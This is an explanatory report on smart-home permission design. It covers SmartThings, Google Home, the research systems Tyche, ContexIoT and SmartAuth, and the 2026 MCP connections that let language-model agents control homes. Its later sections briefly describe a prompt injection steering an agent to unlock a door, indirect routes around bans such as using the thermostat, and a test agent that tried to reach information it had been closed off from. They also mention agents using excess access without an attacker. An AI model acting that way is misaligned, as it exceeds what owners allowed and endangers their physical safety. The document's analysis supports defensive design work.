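Developers can still build SmartApps that run on their own servers. A SmartApp asks the user to choose devices with a particular capability, such as `switch`, and specifies whether it needs to read the devices, command them or both. But a reply in the SmartThings forum thread *SmartApps changes for August 2025*, apparently from the company's staff, describes SmartApps as intended for the developer's own use and recommends OAuth apps instead. OAuth apps use the scopes in the table, which do not distinguish between functions.

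SmartThings has also limited how long some broad permissions last. Users can create personal access tokens that let their own programs control their devices, and they choose the scopes themselves. According to SmartThings' *Authorization and Permissions*, these tokens now expire after 24 hours, while those created before 30 December 2024 could last up to 50 years. In a forum post, nayelyz (2026), a member of SmartThings' developer support team, quoted the company's explanation that the tokens' "very wide scopes/permissions" had become a problem. A thief now has much less time to use a stolen token, but can do just as much with it before it expires.

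### Current permissions on Google Home

Google divides access by home, device type and, for sensitive devices, individual device. Google's *Permissions API on Android* describes how a user approves an app:

1. The user selects a Google Account and then a home.
2. The user chooses which types of device to share. A published app can offer only the types that Google has approved for it.
3. For sensitive types, which include locks, cameras and doorbells, the user chooses individual devices. Someone with three locks could share just one.

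Google asks users to make more decisions where a mistake could do more harm. Users can give an app for dimming lights access to all the lights at once without giving it access to any locks. They can later change an app's access by device type, or individually for sensitive devices.

An app could otherwise get around these limits by creating an automation that gives Google Assistant a command in ordinary language, such as "play some music", since such commands could reach any device in the home. Google therefore requires both the app and the user to have access to the devices that the automation controls, and checks this when the app creates the automation and again when the automation runs.

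Google's app permissions do not separate locking from unlocking. Once a user shares a lock with an app, the app can read the lock's state and control it. Google's developer policies, however, require companies that connect their devices through its cloud service to ask for a second verification, such as a PIN, before any operation that leaves a device less secure. Google's examples include unlocking a door, turning off a camera and disabling a security system.

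Under a rule that requires a second check for more dangerous operations, an app could lock the door every night without interruption, but unlocking it would require a PIN. Unlocking gets extra protection even though the same permission covers locking. However, this depends on each device maker following the rule, and a maker can let users turn off the second check after setting it up.

### Rating the risk of 146 operations

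Google's rule reflects the fact that unlocking is riskier than locking. Rahmati and colleagues also note that turning on a microphone may violate someone's privacy, while turning it off may only stop a voice assistant from working.

Fernandes and colleagues suggested in 2016 that platforms group operations by risk. Turning a light bulb on or off, for example, is less dangerous than doing the same to an alarm. But they warned that risk would be hard to estimate. Rahmati and colleagues developed the idea into a permission model called Tyche, which they tested on SmartThings.

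The three security researchers who supplied the risk ratings covered 146 operations across 61 types of device. Rahmati and colleagues averaged the ratings and used k-means clustering to sort the operations into low-, medium- and high-risk groups. This method divides a set of numbers into a chosen number of groups so that each number is close to its group's average. Here are the results for two SmartThings functions:

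| Function | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | None | `lock()` | `unlock()`, reading the lock's status |
| Switch | Reading the switch's status | None | `on()`, `off()` |

Reading a lock's status is high risk because an app could reveal when the door is unlocked.

The researchers then tested whether ordinary people saw the risks the same way. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. Each participant rated about half of the operations on a scale from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("would not allow"). Half the participants saw only a description of each operation. The others also saw an example of misuse, such as an app turning on a space heater long enough to start a fire.

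The researchers removed people who appeared to have answered at random, including some who gave impossible answers, such as a negative family size. This left 210 of the 400 participants, of whom 116 saw only descriptions and 94 also saw examples of misuse.

| Raters | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Lowest average rating in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 58 | 26 | 2.84 |
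| Users who saw examples of misuse | 20 | 57 | 69 | 2.60 |
| Users who saw only descriptions | 19 | 45 | 82 | 2.43 |

The correlation between users' and experts' ratings was 0.6 for users who saw only descriptions and 0.75 for those who also saw examples of misuse, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Rahmati and colleagues conclude that the two groups' views closely matched, which is roughly true of the order in which they ranked the operations but not of where the high-risk group began. Even the ratings from users who saw examples of misuse put 69 operations in the high-risk group, compared with 26 for the experts.

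The group names can also be misleading. On the users' scale, a 3 meant "medium risk", but every high-risk group in the table started below 3. Clustering shows which operations people consider riskier than others, and it would produce a high-risk group even if none of the operations were very dangerous.

### How Tyche limits an app

Tyche keeps SmartThings' functions and adds a risk level to each request. To ask for low-risk access to devices with batteries, a developer adds one line before the usual request:

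```
lowRiskRequest
input "battery_device", "capability.battery"
```

Higher risk levels include the lower ones, so an app with high-risk access to a lock can use `lock()` as well as `unlock()`. Rahmati and colleagues reason that a user who trusts an app with dangerous operations will not mind it having safer ones. This keeps requests short, but they acknowledge that an app can still have access to operations it does not need.

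The groups can also cause overprivilege. Reading a lock's status is a high-risk operation, so an app that only displays whether the front door is locked would have to request high-risk access, which would also let it unlock the door. Nest's separation of reading from writing would avoid this problem, as would the current SmartThings scopes. A platform could combine that separation with risk levels.

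The researchers could not change SmartThings because its code was private, so they enforced the limits by rewriting apps. Their addition to the Groovy compiler rejects any app that requests a device without giving a risk level. It then inserts a reference monitor into each remaining app, which is code that checks each operation against a table of risk ratings before allowing it. If an app with low-risk access tries a high-risk operation, the monitor blocks it. The compiler also adds code that tells the user which risk levels the app has requested.

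This protects users only if every app goes through the modified compiler, since a malicious developer would have no reason to use it voluntarily. A platform could require the compiler or build the checks into its own software. Rahmati and colleagues also describe no check on event subscriptions, which a malicious battery monitor app used to steal door codes in the 2016 attacks.

### The 60% reduction

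Rahmati and colleagues report that Tyche reduced apps' access to high-risk operations by 60%, based on only three apps that they converted to the new model.

| App | Purpose | High-risk operations before | High-risk operations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Locks doors after a set time | `unlock()`, reading the lock's status | None |
| SmokeProtector | Sounds a siren when it detects smoke | `off()` for the siren | None |
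| EnergySaver | Turns off devices when energy use is high | `on()`, `off()` | `on()`, `off()` |

The three apps started with five high-risk operations and ended with two, a reduction of 60%. With so few operations, a single rating makes a large difference. The calculation counts the siren's `off()` command as high risk, but another table in the paper lists no high-risk operations for alarms. If that command were not rated high risk, the reduction would be from four operations to two, or 50%.

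The case studies show that grouping operations by risk can remove dangerous access from some apps without stopping them from working. Lockdown, for example, lost the ability to unlock the door but could still lock it. Three apps are too few to show how much Tyche would reduce risk across a whole store, and the results varied greatly. Two apps lost all their high-risk operations, while EnergySaver lost none.

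### Whether narrower permissions require more decisions

Rahmati and colleagues warn that permission requests can tire users, based on an earlier Android study in which only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. If people already ignore a short list of permissions, a longer list is unlikely to help.

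Some phone apps ask for permission when they first need it. Doing the same in a home would spread out the requests, but it is difficult. A SmartThings hub has no screen, and the user's phone may not be nearby when an app tries to use a device. The four smart-home platforms that Rahmati and colleagues surveyed, including SmartThings and HomeKit, all asked for permission during installation.

Tyche avoids the extra requests because the user still makes one decision about each function and sees a risk level alongside it, although the initial design adds a second confirmation for high-risk access. The researchers left testing different permission screens to future work. Their survey shows that people can judge the risk of an operation when paid to think about it, but not that they would notice or act on a risk level while installing an app.

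Frequent warnings might also lose their effect. Every app that turns a switch on or off needs high-risk access under Tyche, so users would see the strongest warning for many ordinary lighting apps. They might then, out of habit, approve an app that asks to unlock the door.

A platform can also enforce finer permissions without asking users to make more decisions. For example, the developer of an auto-lock app could request only `lock()`, the user could approve one request to "lock the front door", and the platform could block the app from performing any other operation.

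This would shift the work to developers, and the Nest study suggests that some would do it badly. Nest developers only had to choose between read access and read and write access, and several still appear to have chosen wrongly. Developers may never notice that they have requested too much access, because the app will still work, whereas requesting too little will usually break it. Automatic checks of an app's code could catch some excess requests before the app is published.

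### When the danger depends on circumstances

A fixed risk level assumes that an operation is about equally dangerous wherever and whenever an app uses it, which is a problem for switches. A smart plug's `on()` command might turn on a lamp or a space heater, and the platform may have no information about which one is plugged in. Tyche rates `on()` as high risk for all switches because it could start a fire, and `off()` as high risk because the switch might control a refrigerator or life-support equipment.

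Rating both `on()` and `off()` as high risk is cautious, but the risk level then doesn't distinguish between them. EnergySaver needs only `off()` but also gets `on()`, so an attacker who took over the app could still turn on a heater. Rating both commands as low risk would be worse, since any app with low-risk access could then turn on the heater. Separate permissions for `on()` and `off()` would work better for EnergySaver, but a lighting app needs both.

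More accurate device information would help in some cases. For example, Google may remove a product that presents a space heater as a dimmable light. But in its policy, Google also tells makers of smart switches to list them as switches, even if they control lights, because that is what the physical device is. The platform therefore can't determine from the device type what someone has plugged in. The user could enter this information, but would have to update it whenever they moved the plug.

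Door locks are harder to group by risk because the danger of each operation depends on the situation. Tyche rates unlocking a door as riskier than locking it, but during a fire, locking it could be more dangerous because it could delay people trying to escape and firefighters trying to get in. Many locks open by hand from the inside, which reduces the danger to residents but does not help someone trying to enter.

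Tyche would let an app with medium-risk access lock the door during a fire. An app that unlocks the door when a smoke alarm sounds would need high-risk access, so the user would see a stronger warning for it than for the first app. The stronger warning would be reasonable because the safety app could also unlock the door for a burglar when there is no fire.

The risk of an operation also depends on who lives in the home. Rahmati and colleagues note that being locked out may be a minor problem for most adults but a serious one for an elderly person or a young child. Their survey included only adults, so its ratings may understate such risks.

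Google's policies address some of these dangers by prohibiting apps from endangering users' physical safety, including by automatically adjusting thermostats or smoke detectors in a harmful way. Google can remove an app that breaks this rule, but the rule does not stop an attacker who has taken over a legitimate app.

Tyche uses fixed risk estimates, and the Tyche paper leaves user-specific estimates to future work. Even a rating tailored to one household would be wrong for the lock during a fire, unless the platform could also account for the smoke alarm.

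## Permissions that depend on context and stated purpose

A fixed list of permitted operations can let an app perform one of them at the wrong time. If the list includes `lock()`, the app can lock the front door during a fire as well as at bedtime. Fixed risk levels have the same problem.

Developers can write their apps to check the circumstances before acting. Celik and colleagues suggest that an app that opens the windows in hot weather could also check that someone is home and that it is daytime, so that a burglar could not get in just by turning up the heating. But this protects users only if the developer is careful and honest. Two designs from 2017, ContexIoT and SmartAuth, instead check apps from outside.

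### ContexIoT asks about each new path

Jia, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ContexIoT*, assume that a user who approves an action approves it only in the circumstances they had in mind. Their system, built for the original SmartThings, records how an app came to a sensitive action and asks the user about it if the path is new. It works as follows:

1. Before an app runs, ContexIoT searches its code for sensitive actions. These include 83 device commands and 36 other functions, such as sending a text message or changing the home's mode.
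2. It works out which parts of the code can lead to each action or affect it. There it adds instructions that record what triggered the app, which conditions the app checked, what data it used and where the data came from.
3. When the app reaches a sensitive action, the added code pauses the action and sends the record to a server.
4. The server looks for an earlier decision about the same action in the same context. If it finds none, it sends a prompt to the user's phone and stores the answer.

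The researchers tested a malicious version of a real auto-lock app. It locked the door after a set time, as users would expect, but also unlocked it when an attacker sent a command over the internet. ContexIoT showed a separate prompt for each path, so a user could approve the locking and refuse the unlocking.

A path alone does not always reveal an attack. The battery monitor that stole PIN codes used the same lines of code to send both battery readings and PIN codes. ContexIoT therefore also compares the type of data. It treats battery readings of 99% and 95% as the same context, so the user does not get a new prompt for each reading, but it treats a PIN code as a new context.

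ContexIoT also records data that affects an action indirectly. One of the researchers' malicious apps changed the brightness of a light to tell someone outside whether anyone was home. The app never sent a message, but the brightness depended on whether the home was occupied, and ContexIoT recorded that connection.

### Results and costs of ContexIoT

Jia and colleagues surveyed 29 types of attack on home devices and phones, and built a SmartThings app for each of the 25 that could work on the platform. They ran 22 of these apps in a simulator and checked the modified code of the other three by hand, because the simulator did not support the devices they needed. ContexIoT found all 72 sensitive actions in the 25 apps and distinguished every attack from the app's legitimate behavior. However, the researchers had used these attacks to guide ContexIoT's design, so the test does not show how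 well it would handle an attack built to evade it.

To estimate the number of prompts, the researchers ran 283 of the 502 store apps they had collected, because the simulator could not run the rest. They sent each app random events until 50 in a row produced no new prompt. The apps averaged 3.5 prompts each over their lifetime. The researchers call this an upper bound because most people use only some of an app's features, although random events may have missed some paths. A home with 20 average apps would produce about 70 prompts in total.

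| Test | Added delay |
|---|---|
| 283 apps on simulated devices | 67.1 milliseconds on average (26.7%) |
| Locking a real Schlage lock | 9.6% |
| Sending a text message after a motion sensor's alert | 4.5% |

These figures leave out the time a user takes to answer a prompt, which could matter in an emergency. If an app unlocks the door when the smoke alarm sounds, the first fire could also be the first time the app runs that code path, and the door would stay locked until someone answered the prompt. Jia and colleagues suggest reducing such prompts by copying the decisions of expert users and by automatically approving actions that match the settings the user chose during installation, but they left both ideas to future work.

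### What ContexIoT misses

ContexIoT can identify an attack's path, but the user still has to recognize it as an attack. The researchers did not test whether people can; in the prompt-counting test, their software approved every request automatically. They describe their prompt as a proof of concept that "dumps everything in the context structure to the dialog" and leave a clearer design to future platforms.

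ContexIoT also stores users' answers. Once a user has approved locking the door two minutes after it closes, the system will allow the same execution path during a fire, unless the app's own code checks the smoke alarm. The recorded context covers how the app reached the action, but it may leave out important facts about the home.

Attacks that use tokens stolen from outside services are beyond ContexIoT's scope, as are apps that fail to act, such as a burglar alarm that stays silent during a break-in.

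### SmartAuth compares the description with the code

Tian and colleagues developed SmartAuth, which compares an app's code with its description. The comparison is difficult because the two use different terms. For example, the description of the coffee-machine app that also unlocks the door mentions a shower, while the code refers to a humidity sensor.

SmartAuth extracts the app's triggers and actions from its description using language analysis, and from its code using program analysis. It then matches the two sets using clues such as the names and labels the developer gave the devices. In this app, the sensor is named "bathroom" and the switch is named "coffee".

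| Behavior in the code | Match in the description |
|---|---|
| Humidity in the bathroom passes a set level | Someone takes a shower |
| The switch named "coffee" turns on | The coffee machine turns on |
| The door unlocks | None |

The user then sees a screen that highlights the unlocking. Tian and colleagues argue that users do not need warnings about behavior that the app advertises, so SmartAuth can focus on unexpected behavior. After the user decides what to allow, SmartAuth enforces the decision. Zhou and colleagues explain that it does this by modifying the app, as Tyche does.

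In a lab study with 100 participants, the researchers tested whether this changed people's choices. Half used SmartAuth's screens and half used the ordinary SmartThings ones. Each participant chose one app from each of five pairs of similar apps. In one pair, for example, both apps turned off the lights after a period without motion. One app in every pair had unexpected privileges. Participants who used SmartAuth were significantly more likely to avoid the overprivileged apps.

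Everyone in the experiment had a similar alternative to the riskier app, so they gave up little by avoiding it. In a real store, a user might find only one app that does the job and accept its extra access. The study shows that people can use the information to compare apps, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would refuse an app they wanted.

SmartAuth's analysis took an average of 10.42 seconds per app, and the platform would run it once, before anyone installed the app. None of the apps crashed in the compatibility tests. When the researchers blocked all remote access, which they describe as the extreme case, 3.3% of the apps lost some function.

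A dishonest developer could get around the comparison by writing a broader description, such as "Manages your front door", which could cover locking, unlocking and setting PIN codes. The battery monitor is a different problem because neither its description nor its source code would reveal that it steals PIN codes. ContexIoT would have a better chance of catching this attack because it examines the data while the app runs.

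Neither design handles apps that cause harm only in combination well. Celik and colleagues describe one app that switches lights on and off to make an empty house look occupied, and another that starts the coffee machine and a heater when a light comes on. Together, they can turn on a heater while nobody is home. Each app works as described, and a user may already have approved each path.

### Which people should be allowed to do what

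Context also matters when people control devices directly. He, Golla and colleagues surveyed 425 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk for *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (2018). Each participant considered one of 22 operations, such as playing music or deleting a lock's activity log. They said whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbor should each be able to use it always, sometimes or never.

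Participants wanted different rules for operations on the same device. The table shows the share who answered "never", averaged across the relationships.

| Device | Operation | Never |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | Play music | 32.5% |
| Voice assistant | Order things online | 59.7% |
| Smart lock | Answer the door | 25.6% |
| Smart lock | Delete the activity log | 76.8% |

The figure for answering the door leaves out the 8-year-old, who the researchers assumed would not have a smartphone.

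The differences reflect each operation's possible consequences. Playing music is unlikely to do much harm, while an online order could cost a lot of money. Someone may need to answer the door while the owner is out, but deleting the log removes the record of who used the lock. An average of 93.5% of participants would always let a spouse use an operation, but only 68.4% would always let a spouse delete the log.

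The person's role mattered too. Participants were generally slightly more willing to give access to a visiting relative than to a babysitter. The exception was live video, which 57.1% would never let a relative access, compared with 33.3% for a babysitter, because the video could help the babysitter look after a child.

The researchers also asked which circumstances should affect access. On average, 78.1% of participants chose the user's age, 51.7% the user's recent use of the device and 43.6% who else was nearby. The importance of some factors depended on the operation. For example, 81% said a camera's location mattered for live video, and 68.2% said the time of day mattered for turning a lawn mower on or off.

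A platform that could detect all these circumstances would still need to know what each household wanted. Some participants would be more permissive when they were nearby because they could supervise, while others would be less permissive because the person wanting access could ask them. Age was often a stand-in for responsibility or skill with technology, neither of which a platform can easily measure.

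Refusing access by mistake can also cause problems. Participants who would always allow a person to check whether a door was locked called a wrongful refusal a major inconvenience in 63.9% of responses. Some participants worried that blocking a spouse would suggest a lack of trust.

The study divided 425 participants among 22 operations, so only about 19 people judged each one, and the individual percentages are rough. The situations were also hypothetical. The study supports the general finding that one permission for a whole device does not match what people want, but it concerned access for people, and participants may want different rules for apps.

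### The case for judging need by purpose

A babysitter may need live video because of the job the parents have given them. The same reasoning can apply to apps. A user gives an app access so that it can do a particular job, and the description is usually the user's main source of information about that job. If an operation does not help the app do what the description promises, the user has not knowingly agreed to it. The app should therefore need separate approval for:

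excess over the stated purpose = operations in the app's code − operations the description accounts for

This standard can catch a malicious app that uses all its access, such as a coffee app that calls `unlock()` even though unlocking isn't part of its job. Subtracting the permissions an app uses from those it was granted would miss this. Zhou and colleagues attribute this kind of overprivilege to the gap between what users think an app can do and what it can actually do.

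Purpose is the right standard in principle, since a permission is excessive only if the app does not need it for its job. But a written description may not record that job accurately, and the user's approval may be a poor check on it.

Many descriptions are vague. Celik and colleagues give the example of an IFTTT rule called "Santa Detector", which is described as sending a notification "when Santa arrives". Software cannot easily determine from this which event starts the rule or what data it needs. A checker that flags everything the description does not mention will produce many false warnings, but a more lenient one may miss an attack. Developers also write the descriptions themselves, so judging apps against their descriptions lets developers influence the limits on their own apps.

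Users may also approve access they do not understand. Tian and colleagues note that few people act on permission screens or even understand them, and few users in the battery-monitor survey realized the app could steal door codes. SmartAuth helped people choose between similar apps, which suggests better screens can help. But approval shows only that the user accepted the request, and someone who wants the coffee app may accept the unlocking along with it.

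Purposes also change. A participant in the study by He and colleagues would give a neighbor access during a vacation, a reason that would end when the family came home. An app's purpose can change when its developer adds a feature. SmartThings automatically updated every user's copy of an app, and Jia and colleagues warn that an attacker could use updates to add malicious code gradually. SmartAuth would have to repeat its comparison after each update. ContexIoT would prompt the user about any new path, but the user would have to decide whether it was a useful feature or an attack.

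### Both designs need code they can inspect

ContexIoT and SmartAuth both need an app's code before the app runs. ContexIoT uses the code to find sensitive actions and insert its checks, and SmartAuth uses it to find behavior that the description does not mention. ContexIoT's prompts stay manageable because an app's code contains a limited number of paths, so after enough events the app usually stops producing new prompts.

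Some apps are harder to inspect because they choose at run time which function to call. Celik and colleagues found ten such apps in their collection and show how an app could download a function's name from an outside server. Because the app's code contains a fixed set of functions, an analysis tool can assume that the call might reach any of them, though this may produce false warnings. ContexIoT also records the name that the app actually uses.

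Chalmers' *Building Practical Security Systems for the Post-app Smart Home*, a talk abstract, describes how researchers adapted code inspection from phone apps to platforms such as SmartThings. That approach is harder to use now that SmartThings developers run complex automations on their own servers, where the platform does not control the code. A language-model agent is also hard to inspect this way, because it has no fixed program that lists in advance what it will do.

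## What home platforms now let language-model agents do

A language-model agent has no fixed program to inspect, so a platform has to limit it mainly by restricting its access. In 2026, several home platforms introduced official ways for agents to connect, mostly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

The studies of SmartThings apps suggest checking whether each connection lets the owner share a single device, allow the agent to read a device's state without controlling it, permit only one operation or set a time limit. If the home platform checks every request against these limits, the agent cannot exceed them. A confirmation prompt in the agent's own app protects the home only if the app works properly and the user reads the prompt.

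### Google Home MCP

Google announced Home MCP on 16 September 2026. Claude, Hermes, OpenClaw and Google's Antigravity can use it, as Li (2026) reported in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*, and so can any other agent that supports MCP tools. Early access covers only US subscribers to Google's $20-a-month Premium Advanced plan, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*.

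A connected agent can reach every device in the home and the event history behind it, according to Constantin. Google's early testers used this access in several ways:

- Agents summarized footage from several cameras.
- Parents could ask what their children did after getting home, and receive the video clips.
- Agents counted the week's loads of laundry and worked out how long the lights had stayed on.
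- An agent that had finished a long task could announce it through a Google Home speaker.

Most of these uses require only read access, but read access to a whole house reveals a great deal. On the original SmartThings, a lock's events alone showed when people came and went. An agent connected to count laundry loads could also infer from the doorbell and lights when the house is usually empty.

To connect an agent, the user creates a Google Cloud project and enables the Home API. The user then configures an OAuth consent screen, obtains a client ID and secret, enters the address to which Google should return the agent's login, and publishes the result as an app. The same user configures and approves the request, so the consent screen provides little independent check. Ordinary apps face more scrutiny because their developers must pass certification before launch, according to Google's *Home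 APIs enabling all developers to build for the home*.

Google suggests that users ask the agent to do the configuration, so the agent helps set up its own access. Constantin found that the prompt Google supplied for this still pointed to a test server, a sign that the product was at an early stage.

Google's setup guide warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. The warning tells owners about the risk but does not reduce it.

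The ban on unlocking doors reduces it. Constantin's article describes the ban as covering unlocking in one place and all use of door locks in another, so it is unclear whether an agent may lock a door. Either version is stricter than Google's policy for companies that connect devices through its cloud, which allows unlocking after a second check such as a PIN.

If Google enforces the ban on its own servers, it will hold even when a prompt injection leads an agent to try to open the door. But banning one operation does not block indirect routes, such as changing the thermostat to open temperature-controlled windows.

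Google also runs a separate, similarly named service, the Google Home Developer MCP Server. Developers connect it to their coding tools to search Google's documentation and investigate problems that users have reported with the developers' products. They can search public documentation without logging in, but they must log in to use the diagnostic tools, one of which retrieves logs and device histories for a sample of the reported problems. None of the tools Google lists for this server can operate a device.

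### Two levels of access in Home Assistant

Home Assistant is open-source software that people run on their own hardware at home. It represents each sensor, control or function as an entity, so a single device may have several. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the official guide to connecting outside agents, describes two built-in sets of tools.

| Tool set | What an agent can do with it |
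|---|---|
| Device control | Read and control the entities that the owner has exposed to voice assistants |
| Home Assistant | Read all entities, logs and history, manage integrations, and perform any action |

An integration is software that connects Home Assistant to a particular kind of device or service. Only administrator accounts can use the second set.

Assist, Home Assistant's own assistant, can control devices but offers no administrative tasks. The owner chooses on a settings page which entities it can reach. Language models that work inside Home Assistant face the same restriction. For example, according to Home Assistant's *OpenAI* page, an OpenAI model gets access through Assist and can control only what the owner has exposed.

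Letting the owner expose individual entities rather than whole devices solves the problem of the SmartThings battery monitor that could also unlock the door. If a lock reports its battery level through a separate entity, the owner can expose that entity but not the lock itself. This does not help with an agent that only needs to lock the door at night, because the guide describes no way to expose locking without unlocking.

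The same list of exposed entities applies to voice commands and to agents that use Device control, so someone who exposed the front-door lock to lock it by voice has also exposed it to any such agent.

The Home Assistant tool set removes these limits. Its "Call action" tool can perform any action Home Assistant offers, including on a lock the owner never exposed.

### What a new connection includes by default

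According to the guide, an agent that connects to a newly set-up Home Assistant server gets every tool set, including those that integrations add later, unless the owner changes the settings. An integration that someone installs next year could therefore widen the access of an agent connected today. The notes for the November release, *2026.11* (Nijhof, 2026), describe a stricter rule, under which a new tool set becomes available only after an administrator attaches it.

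Owners who set up the server before this option existed keep the tool sets they selected. Newcomers therefore get the widest access, though they are probably the least likely to know they have a choice.

By default, only an administrator can connect an agent. This stops guests and children from connecting one, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do once connected.

Home Assistant has a read-only setting, which is off by default. When the owner turns it on, the server offers only tools that their developers have marked as making no changes. This removes "Call action" and the tools that control devices. If the owner combines this setting with Device control, the agent can read the exposed entities but do nothing else.

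The settings apply to a web address rather than to an agent, which makes a mistake easy. The server has one main address and a further address for each tool set:

| Address | Tools | Administrator required | Can be read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, default settings | All sets, including later ones | Yes | Yes |
| Main, Device control only | Exposed entities | Yes, unless the owner changes it | Yes |
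| Device control | Exposed entities | No | No |
| Home Assistant | Everything | Yes | No |

The settings for the main address don't apply to the individual addresses, so an owner who turns on read-only and then gives the agent the Home Assistant address has given it full control.

The agent's own software may add another check. Claude asks the user before it uses a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow that tool. But "Call action", like IFTTT's `run_action`, covers very different operations under one approval. A user who selects "always allow" to stop the prompts for lamp commands also allows door commands without a prompt.

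### Three releases that widened access

Home Assistant made agents easier to connect and then expanded what they could do. Nijhof (2026) announced one-click connection for AI assistants in *2026.10*, the notes for the 7 October release. Writing for the French technology site Clubic, Grumiaux (2026) welcomed the simpler connection in *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison à ChatGPT* but advised readers to check some settings before giving an assistant access to their devices.

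Assistants could already search for devices, review logs and look up past measurements. The 4 November release let them call actions and reload integrations. Nijhof noted that an assistant could now act on a setup as well as read it, and told users to "give it the access you are comfortable with and no more". This is the principle of least privilege, but users have to apply it themselves, and the default settings start with broad access.

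The 2 December release, which Nijhof described in *2026.12* (2026), let assistants add integrations and organize a home's rooms and devices. Adding an integration can change which devices and services the platform reaches, so an agent with this ability can do far more than one limited to operating existing devices.

In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) describes a system full of abandoned entities, duplicate integrations and broken automations that he had put off fixing. He connected Claude to audit the entities and build scripts. The audit needs wide read access, because an agent cannot find a forgotten entity if it sees only those the owner remembered to expose. The agent does not necessarily need permission to operate the lock as well.

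Since November, Home Assistant has kept a searchable list of actions showing what caused each one, when it happened and which user was responsible. Since December, it has also shown when a long-lived access token was last used. These records help an owner find out what an agent did, but only afterwards. They help less if the agent signs in with the owner's account, because its actions may then look like the owner's.

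### A research team that passed over the narrow interface

In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) of Oregon State University wanted agents that could repair a Home Assistant system after failures such as a power cut, a lost network connection or an automation that stopped halfway. They decided against Assist because its scope was "very limited" and left out all administrative tasks.

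They instead used Home Assistant's REST API, a general programming interface through which software can manage devices, integrations and automations. The researchers gave the agent an access token meant to simulate a privileged user's access, and added several restrictions of their own:

- They wrote each of the agent's tools by hand, so the agent could make only the kinds of request they had prepared.
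- The token was temporary, and an authorized user could revoke it before it expired.
- The agent had no tools for the part of the software that manages the operating system and network settings.
- The test home mixed simulated devices with real ones such as a smart light, and included no critical devices.

The researchers then asked the agent for information from the parts of the system they had closed off. It tried to get the information with the tools it had, and failed. That is a mildly encouraging sign that the restrictions work, but the agent tried anyway, despite lacking the right tool. If a permitted tool had offered an indirect route, the agent might have found it.

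The agent could request only the operations its hand-written tools offered, but Home Assistant would accept any operation the token allowed. As with IFTTT, someone who stole the token could use all of those operations, including ones the tools left out, until the token expired or an authorized user revoked it.

The study left out critical devices, a sensible precaution for an experiment, so it provides no evidence about how safely such an agent would control a lock or an alarm. Yet the failure scenarios it describes include threats to life.

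The agents performed worst on the tasks that had motivated the wider access. The researchers scored each model's commands against the expected ones using F1, which penalizes both missing and unnecessary commands and is 100% for a perfect match. On everyday requests involving several devices, the best result was 89.9%. On 25 failure scenarios, no model averaged above 48.6%. The tests used inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably do better. Still, an agent that issues many wrong commands can do more damage with a privileged user's access than with access to only a short list of exposed lights.

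Home Assistant's November release removed much of the need for such custom work, since an administrator can now give an agent broad access through the official server. This is easier than writing tools by hand, but the server's defaults are less restrictive than the tools these researchers wrote.

### Homey

Athom's home platform, Homey, introduced an MCP server earlier in 2026 and became available directly in ChatGPT in June, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT just made managing your Homey smart home a whole lot easier* (2026). Users previously had to set up the server connection by hand, but can now connect their account with one click.

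Homey's original connection to ChatGPT let the model check and control devices and start Flows, Homey's automations. Homey has since added tools for renaming devices, moving them between zones, and creating and changing Flows. As with Home Assistant, the agent can now configure the home as well as control it.

### What an owner can limit

The table compares the main kinds of access. The SmartThings row covers the ordinary scopes for outside programs, which would also apply to an agent that a developer connected as an outside program.

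| Access | One device | Reading only | One operation | Time limit | Who enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home MCP | No | Unclear | Unclear, though no agent can unlock doors | Unclear | Google |
| Home Assistant, Device control | Yes, by exposing only its entities | Yes, at the main address | No | None described | Home Assistant |
| Home Assistant, all tool sets | No | Yes, at the main address | No | None described | Home Assistant |
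| Home Assistant token with hand-written tools | Yes, if the tools allow only that | Yes, if the tools allow only that | Yes, if the tools allow only that | Yes | Whoever wrote the tools, and Home Assistant for the time limit |
| SmartThings scopes | Yes | Yes | No | 24 hours for personal tokens | SmartThings |

The answers for Google rest on press reports of an early version, so they may change as the product develops.

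None of the ready-made options clearly lets an owner permit locking but not unlocking. Google comes closest, but its ban on unlocking applies to everyone. An owner cannot lift it so that an agent can let in a plumber, or extend it to the oven if that is the greater worry. Owners who want to choose the operations themselves have to write their own tools, as Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez did, which few households could manage.

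Read-only access is easier to get. Home Assistant and SmartThings both support it, and it would be enough for an agent that counts laundry loads or looks for broken automations. On Home Assistant, however, the owner has to find the setting and turn it on.

Time limits on access would be less useful for an agent that can create automations, because an automation can keep running after that access ends. Homey lets ChatGPT create automations, called Flows, and the agent that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez built wrote working automations for Home Assistant. An owner who disconnects an agent would need to check which automations it left behind.

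## Whether the findings about apps apply to agents

The studies of SmartThings and IFTTT measured software that followed fixed instructions. Applying their findings to language-model agents requires an argument with five premises.

| Premise | Where the evidence about agents comes from |
|---|---|
| Agents get more access than their tasks need | MCP servers for databases and general computer use |
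| The cause lies in the design of platforms and tools | MCP applications, OAuth and home platforms |
| Outsiders can reach the excess access | An attack on appliances in a home |
| Agents may use the excess without an attacker | Simulated office, coding and infrastructure tasks |
| The harm can be physical | An attack on appliances in a home |

If all five hold, a homeowner has at least as much reason to limit an agent's access as to limit an app's. The argument is weakest where it relies on evidence from databases and office work, because a home agent has different tools and gets different requests.

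### What an agent needs

Researchers could estimate what a SmartThings app needed by reading its code. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain why this does not work for agents. An app usually does one job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it, and anyone with the code can check the list. An agent has no fixed job and no code that sets one out, so the permissions it needs depend on the user's latest request.

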